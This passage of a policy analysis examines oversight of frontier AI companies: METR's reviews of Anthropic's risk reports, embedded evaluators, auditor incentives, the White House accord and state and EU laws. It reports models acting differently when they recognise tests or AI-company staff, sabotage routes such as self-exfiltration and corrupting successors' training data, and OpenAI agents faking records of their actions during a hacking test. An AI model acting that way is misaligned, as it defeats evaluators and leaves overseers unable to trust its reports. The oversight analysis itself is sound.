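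The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the removal of the commitment to pause. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that was founded on the fear that AI could end humanity and is now losing allies who helped shape it.

Anthropic's own documents support the first accusation. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and telling investors that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus has to warn investors about commercial risks, so its emphasis may not match how the founders talk among themselves. But the company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus, which usually isn't the case for a speech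 or an essay.

In a September essay quoted by NPR, Amodei described Anthropic's course as a "middle way" between two worse alternatives. He wrote that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He defends the company by comparing its course with what would happen without it, but the signers judge it by whether anyone can safely build such systems now. Anthropic could be more careful than every competitor and still not be safe, so the accusation and much of the defence could both be true.

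A long list of famous names is also limited evidence. The signers disagree about a great deal, including whether AI development should go faster or slower. Some probably signed because they think Anthropic is reckless, and others perhaps because they think it exaggerates danger and calls itself safe for commercial advantage. They all complain that the company's words don't match its conduct.

Even a strong trust might not satisfy them. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI, so trustees who accept the founders' strategy won't see the race to build it as a breach of the mission. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that experts told the Associated Press the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. In the same article, Sarah Kreps, a Cornell University professor who studies technology policy, said the real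 test would come when public benefit became costly. The trustees can prepare for that test by choosing directors who have considered what evidence would persuade them to stop, and who would say it was time to stop even if the founders still disagreed.

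## What would make outside review independent?

OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees could question managers more effectively if they had evidence the managers had not selected. External evaluators, outside organisations that test models or review a company's safety claims, could supply it. But the company usually chooses the evaluators, decides what they may see and can remove passages from their reports. Even a skilled and honest evaluator may therefore miss a danger or be unable to explain to the public one that it finds.

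### Four kinds of outside review

Evaluators can test a model, review a company's risk report, audit whether its controls work, or examine the decision to go ahead. A company can do well in one kind of review and badly in another.

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, because someone with more time or better tools might succeed where the testers failed. Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. A model that complies with 1% of such requests would still refuse all 300 about 5% of the time, so the testers can't confidently rule out a failure rate slightly below 1%. At a 1% rate, a million harmful requests from users would produce 10,000 harmful answers. This calculation holds only if real attackers ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, which is an optimistic assumption.

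Models may also behave differently for testers. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported that leading models adapt to the apparent identity of the user, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that these signs are no longer visible in newer models.

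A reviewer of a risk report checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. This can expose bad reasoning without any new tests, but the reviewer can't notice a worrying result that the company left out.

An audit of controls checks whether safeguards are in operation. An auditor who visited OpenAI in early July 2026 could have found that nobody had switched on the monitoring software for the company's cyberattack tests. But a control can work as designed and still be too weak, so a review also needs to include attempts to defeat it.

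An outsider reviewing the decision itself has to find out what the decision-makers knew, who objected and which alternatives they considered. Of the four, only this kind of review could show that an executive ignored a clear warning. It requires drafts, minutes and private interviews, which companies are most reluctant to provide. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover OpenAI's decisions. A full review can show whether anyone seriously asked how much risk the public should bear, but it can't settle that question.

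### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

The most detailed public examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, a model already in public use, was very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. Anthropic had considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's systems.

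METR received the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, although the company could have released some information from one of them.

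METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements with the argument. First, Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as artificial. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that these tests had missed, so there could have been more. Second, Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small staff survey.

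Anthropic's private answers to METR contained information that was not in the report, and they changed some of METR's judgments. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. This helped persuade METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted to methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes.

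### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), looked more closely at the staff survey. It examined the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's own tests for this, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees.

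The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Employees also read in the survey that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule the danger in or out, and one table had questions about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have encouraged reassuring answers.

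Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them individually, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a no. METR prepared an updated review in the expectation that Anthropic would correct this. It kept its main criticisms of the survey and its advice to ask more people and let them give exact percentages.

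METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mostly because of evidence from outside the original risk report. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report.

This matters for judging release decisions, because Anthropic could not have known in advance how months of public use would go. METR said it would have asked for more information if it hadn't had the outside evidence, and that information might have satisfied it before the release. But a good outcome doesn't show that the company had good enough reasons for the release at the time.

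### Why tests before release miss earlier dangers

Much outside testing takes place in the weeks before a model's release. By then, the company may have used the model internally for months. Someone could already have stolen its weights, or the model could have inserted hidden flaws into the company's code. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during an internal test.

Late testing also gives evaluators little influence. If they find a problem a week before launch, managers can add a filter or delay the release, but they can't easily change how they trained the model. Evaluators present during training could have seen the problem develop and asked for a change when it was easier to make.

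METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the group's pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered four weeks in February and March rather than a single product launch. A periodic review like this can include models that customers will never see, but an incident between two reviews may go unnoticed for some time.

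Reviews can also take too long. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's most detailed review of the report appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. That is about the usual gap between major releases, so the company may have a newer model by the time the public reads such a review.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's commitment.

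Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, for the equivalent of about two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic formally announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and said it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

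Six METR employees now have company equipment and desks at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In a company of about 5,300 employees, six evaluators can investigate a few important questions thoroughly but can't watch everything.

Access to staff may be more useful than access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with no documents. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer can explain in five minutes which of 200 test results worried her colleagues. She will probably speak more freely if her manager isn't in the room and doesn't find out whom the auditors interviewed.

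Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR, which spent time at Anthropic, also saw a private version, which was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

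METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but it left out the uncertainty that a director deciding whether to slow down would most want to know about.

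Gyges argues that METR still can't act as a real check, because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. A bank supervisor represents a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. This is a fair objection to the comparison with banking, but evaluators without formal power can still be useful if they report to someone who has it, such as OpenAI's safety committee or the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust. To help those directors, the evaluators would have to give them the complete report directly, not through the managers whose work it criticises.

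### What Anthropic kept from the public

In May 2026, Anthropic could have blocked METR's review, but it did not and removed nothing. Under a new arrangement, Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic could also have blocked a brief review that Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before the new arrangement and based their review on the risk report alone.

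Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive information from METR's main study of how fast the company was progressing, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

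The missing evidence matters more because METR's figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3. METR's estimate from one index of test scores was 1.9, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Other experts might have interpreted the same material differently, but they can't see enough of it to do their own analysis.

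A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. The company's head for the UK and Ireland accepted in her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to keep it from a committee that could read it in private.

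Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit. A detailed account of how the company speeds up AI research could help less careful companies do the same, which would increase the danger METR was studying. But this argument doesn't apply to having a second team of experts read the evidence in a secure room and publish only whether they agree with METR, which would give the public much better grounds for trusting the result.

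Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders can hardly judge an investigation if the evaluator publishes only its overall conclusion. If the evaluator also publishes its evidence and methods, other scientists can spot weak work, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator. Six weeks later, METR published a report that fell well short of this ideal, but METR had secured the right to tell readers so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under those terms, a company could still hide an awkward result, but readers would know that something was missing.

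### Why payment matters

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a different problem because Anthropic directly funds the evaluation work. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture will try to make new models misbehave, assess whether they do what people intend and test their safeguards.

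Accenture is also an important business partner of Anthropic and uses its programming tool, Claude Code, more widely than any other customer. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and said that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on its Claude models. If an Accenture evaluator recommended withdrawing a model, colleagues who sell services built on Claude could lose business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published a month after the contract, evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its managers may still be eager to keep such a prominent client.

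An invented example shows how payment can influence a reviewer who never consciously lies. Suppose the reviewer hopes for future contracts worth $20 million, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing them by 30 percentage points, an expected cost of $6 million. A report that is too mild would do $40 million of damage to the reviewer's reputation if discovered, but the chance of discovery is only 5%, so its expected cost is $2 million. The reviewer therefore has a financial reason to be mild. If random checks by a second reviewer raised the chance of discovery to 25%, the expected cost of a misleading report would rise to $10 million, more than that of a harsh one. It would also help if the company didn't choose the reviewer, because it could no longer punish a harsh report by ending the contract.

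### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists tested both remedies in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to have their pollution measured by an auditor they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system, run with the state's environmental regulator.

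The researchers randomly chose 233 of the trial's 473 plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny pieces of soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. This average reduction was modest relative to the differences between plants, and it came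 mostly from the dirtiest ones.

The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives and that better audits can change what companies do. Neither finding is specific to factories. But the researchers made several changes at once, so the trial can't show how much central payment would have achieved without random assignment and repeated measurements.

Safety reviews of AI models are also harder to check than pollution audits. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit, but two competent, honest teams may disagree about whether a model could escape human control. The Gujarat regulator could act against plants that broke the rules, so the plants had a reason to care about an honest report. An accurate report on an AI model might change nothing if the company is free to ignore it.

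Assigning evaluators to companies at random would leave a company no way to reward the most lenient one. This would hold even with only three evaluators, although random assignment seems difficult when there are few companies and few qualified evaluators. A central body could also pick one in five tests for a second team to repeat. Comparing their raw results would show whether one team had been careless, even if the teams disagreed on some judgments.

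### Companies, pooled funds or governments

Anthropic agrees that its arrangement is not ideal. According to Stanciuc, when the company announced the Accenture contract, it said that evaluators should be funded from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet.

| Who pays | Advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company under review | The work can start at once | The reviewer may fear losing the contract | Accenture at Anthropic |
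| A pool that several companies pay into | One company can't cut off a critic | The companies may jointly prefer lenient reviewers | The pool in the Gujarat trial, run by outsiders |
| A government | The reviewer needs no commercial client | Ministers may cut the budget or want faster AI development | UK AI Security Institute |
| Donors | The reviewer charges the company no fee | The company still controls access | METR |

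METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it received free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. METR says several other companies have also given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because its staff know that a company could withdraw this help.

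A pool would work best if the companies had to contribute and somebody else chose the evaluators. Much of the benefit would disappear if a company could leave after a critical report or vote on who got the next assignment. Contributions could depend on how much computing power each company uses to train models, since that is roughly related to how much work evaluators would have to do.

Government reviewers already test models. A British minister told Parliament on 3 December that the AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Governments can also keep secrets and, if legislators allow it, demand information. But a government that hopes for investment from AI companies, or wants their models for its military, has a conflict of interest. Using both a publicly funded institute and nonprofit evaluators paid from a pool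 would be safer than relying on either alone, because the same pressure is unlikely to silence both.

### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Even well-funded reviewers need to know that the company can't dismiss them for an unwelcome conclusion and has to respond to their findings. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on services such as Facebook and Instagram, is a useful precedent for both requirements. Suzanne Nossel discussed its lessons in Just Security in September 2026.

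Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a separate trust, which it funded with an initial $130 million. Meta's managers therefore can't stop a member's pay over a ruling they dislike, and the trustees are not allowed to remove members for how they decide cases. Meta must obey the board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's broader policy recommendations but must reply to them publicly within 60 days.

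An AI company could adopt similar rules fairly easily. It could appoint evaluators for a fixed term and end their contract early only for listed reasons, such as a serious leak. It could also promise to answer each major finding in writing by a set date. For example, the company could quickly accept or reject METR's advice to let employees give exact percentages in surveys, and readers of the next risk report could see what it had done. Anthropic's trustees can also ask for outside review, though thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that they had not done so for the August report.

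The board's history also shows the limits of formal independence. In 2021, it complained that Facebook (now Meta) had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review. The members had secure positions and funding but still depended on the company for information. Meta also picked the board's first leaders and left most decisions about how its products work outside the board's binding powers.

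Meta can usually reverse a mistaken decision about a post, so its Oversight Board can spend weeks on a case after the company has acted. Review at that stage is too late for a model whose weights are public. AI evaluators therefore need earlier access than the Oversight Board has, and somebody must be able to delay the model's release until they finish.

### Friendly, scarce and vulnerable reviewers

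Evaluators who sit among a company's employees learn a lot, but they may also start to think like them. Chiodo warned that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks come to see employees as friends, which makes criticism harder. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges adds that the two groups were already close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

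METR has published criticism despite these ties. It found a miscounted survey answer, called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and told readers how much of its later report the company had removed. This doesn't rule out a subtler bias, such as reading ambiguous evidence in the company's favour. METR could reduce the problem by rotating staff between companies and having colleagues who never worked at the company challenge the draft. A rule against taking a job at a company for a year or two after evaluating it would also help, though it might deter some good candidates from becoming evaluators.

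Few people would make good outside evaluators. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can properly audit that role's work. AI companies want to hire most of the people who could do this. If each of five companies took in six evaluators, they would need 30 people with rare skills, and probably many more for continuous work. Companies can help by giving evaluators better tools and clear records. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes. Less experienced staff can run these once an expert has designed them.

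Companies also worry about leaks, with some reason, since an evaluator with secrets from four competing companies is an attractive target. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and spent a large amount of its credits. In May, other attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Working on the company's own computers, as METR now does at Anthropic, reduces the risk of leaks but makes it easier for the company to see what the evaluators are looking at.

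### A standards body run by the companies

Evaluators would be in a stronger position if common rules specified what companies must show them. Stanciuc noted in September 2026 that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may access or must report. Each evaluator therefore negotiates these terms with a company that can choose someone less demanding instead.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body for AI safety, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The three companies know better than anyone which tests are practical, and they could agree on rules much faster than a legislature. Common rules would also put a careful company at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors would have to meet the same requirements.

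But the companies would write the rules for their own inspection. They could set standards that all three already meet, or allow so many redactions that nobody could check the results. They could also set requirements that only large companies can afford, which would protect them from new competitors without making anyone safer. Having a majority of independent members and publishing drafts and objections would make this less likely, as long as the companies could not replace the members or withhold their funding.

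Cotra argues that scientists don't yet have settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. If she is right, a detailed checklist adopted in early 2027 could reward companies for passing tests that reveal little about the danger. The new body could instead begin with rules about evidence, such as requiring companies to let evaluators interview staff without managers present, to keep records of failed tests, and to report any disagreement with the evaluators to the board before a release.

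## What do laws and government agreements require?

METR's staff can work at Anthropic only because the company lets them in. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three states require companies to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious accidents. None of their laws lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous. The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model, but probably only after it is on sale. In a voluntary agreement with the White House, companies promise more oversight by directors than the state laws require, but they face no penalty for breaking it.

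### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

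- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also has to ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

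This is close to the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. The most valuable part is that the auditors can go directly to the directors. The accord could make the most difference at SpaceX, because xAI's safety framework gives the board no role.

The accord had no dates at first. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines below, which the White House published on 3 December.

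| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check whether the company is complying |

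Under the accord, a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor faces no penalty. The text mentions possible future laws but doesn't commit the government to any. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

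The commitments don't include publishing what the auditors find. They also set no qualifications for auditors and no rule on who selects or pays them, so a company could hire a firm that depends on it for business. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to measure a company against.

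The board committee's duty to get problems fixed could justify delaying a model's release, but the accord doesn't give the committee a veto. Directors who wanted to stop a release would have to use the board's ordinary power over the chief executive.

The federal government also has a voluntary arrangement for examining models before release, under a June 2026 executive order. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes it as continuing the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, now focused on cybersecurity and national security. A draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. After companies and investors objected, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

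### Four sets of binding rules

The three state laws share the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the state threshold, and the resulting duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

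| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Company chooses, publishes and follows its own practices | As in California | As in California, but an auditor assesses internal controls | Code: named people or bodies oversee, manage and check the largest risks |
| Outside review | Company discloses how far it used outside evaluators | As in California | Annual audit of compliance | Code: outside evaluation, with exceptions |
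| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the most serious risks; anonymous internal channel | No section of its own | Protection and confidential channels | EU whistleblower directive; code forbids retaliation |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
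| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

### California: promises that a company must keep

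California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and reviews its safeguards before a release or extensive internal use. The company must also describe its internal governance, but the law doesn't prescribe a structure, so a framework that let the chief executive decide every release could comply.

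The law's main innovation is requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't, so promises that used to be voluntary now have some legal force. But a company can still rewrite those promises, and it has 30 days after an important change to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this would let a company relax a rule and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

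SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a company that names a committee and requires its consent is easier to sue. It would be hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken its commitment that "the appropriate governance function" will judge the remaining risk, since outsiders don't know exactly who that is.

A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates disaster response, summaries of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries are confidential and due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the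 originals for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The duty to report accidents is narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
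- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

California may have no right to a report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI accidents so far. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The attack might still qualify under the category on deception, because some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in the records of what they had done, and the test concerned hacking, not deceiving OpenAI. But the company could argue that these were small experiments that didn't materially increase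 the risk of a catastrophe.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may deter it more than the penalty. A known breach of the law would also strengthen a shareholder suit against directors under Delaware's duty of oversight.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have addressed this by requiring annual audits from 2030, when the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) expected more AI auditors to be available. Legislators left the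 requirement out of the final law.

### New York: a specialised office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the act's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's.

The main difference is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can write its own rules, so it could make some requirements more precise as the technology changes without waiting for the legislature. Large developers will pay its administrative costs, according to BillTrack50, which gives the office income outside the general state budget.

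Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The requirement is closer to a business registration than a licence, because the filing doesn't depend on whether a model is safe. The office learns from the statements which companies it has to supervise, and it publishes a list of them.

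The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report as required or makes false statements. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the financial stakes "modest".

### Illinois: an audit every year

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats most of California's requirements and adds the annual audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from relying on companies' own documents to having outsiders verify them.

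The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

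The auditor then writes and signs a report on whether the company has substantially complied, explaining any important departures. The report must cover the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. This could be the most useful part for judging who really makes safety decisions. For example, an auditor could point out that a head of safety is responsible for a safeguard but has no power to delay a release when that safeguard fails.

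The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state can ask to see the report, but that copy may also be redacted. The audit provision doesn't require the auditor to report to the board, though a sensible board would ask for the unredacted report.

The company still chooses and pays its auditor, which was one of the problems with pollution audits in Gujarat. The ban on payment tied to results prevents an obvious bribe, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again next year. The audit also covers compliance with the law, and therefore with the company's own framework, so a company with weak rules could pass every year.

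According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the act.

### The European Union: reasons to a regulator

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. They must test models with systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance in another way.

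The safety chapter contains more rules on internal governance than the state laws. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing the largest risks, managing them and checking that the risk management works. A board committee or similar body should handle oversight, and the people responsible must have enough staff, money and access to information.

Before or shortly after it puts a model on the market, the company must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed. The company also needs independent external evaluations, unless the model is similar enough to one already known to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could become important because qualified evaluators are scarce.

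Deadlines for reporting accidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category much better than it fits California's definition. It is less clear whether the code covered the model that led the attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

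The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Who the law protects when they speak up

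SB 53 bars companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with authority over the problem, but the law doesn't list newspapers among the recipients.

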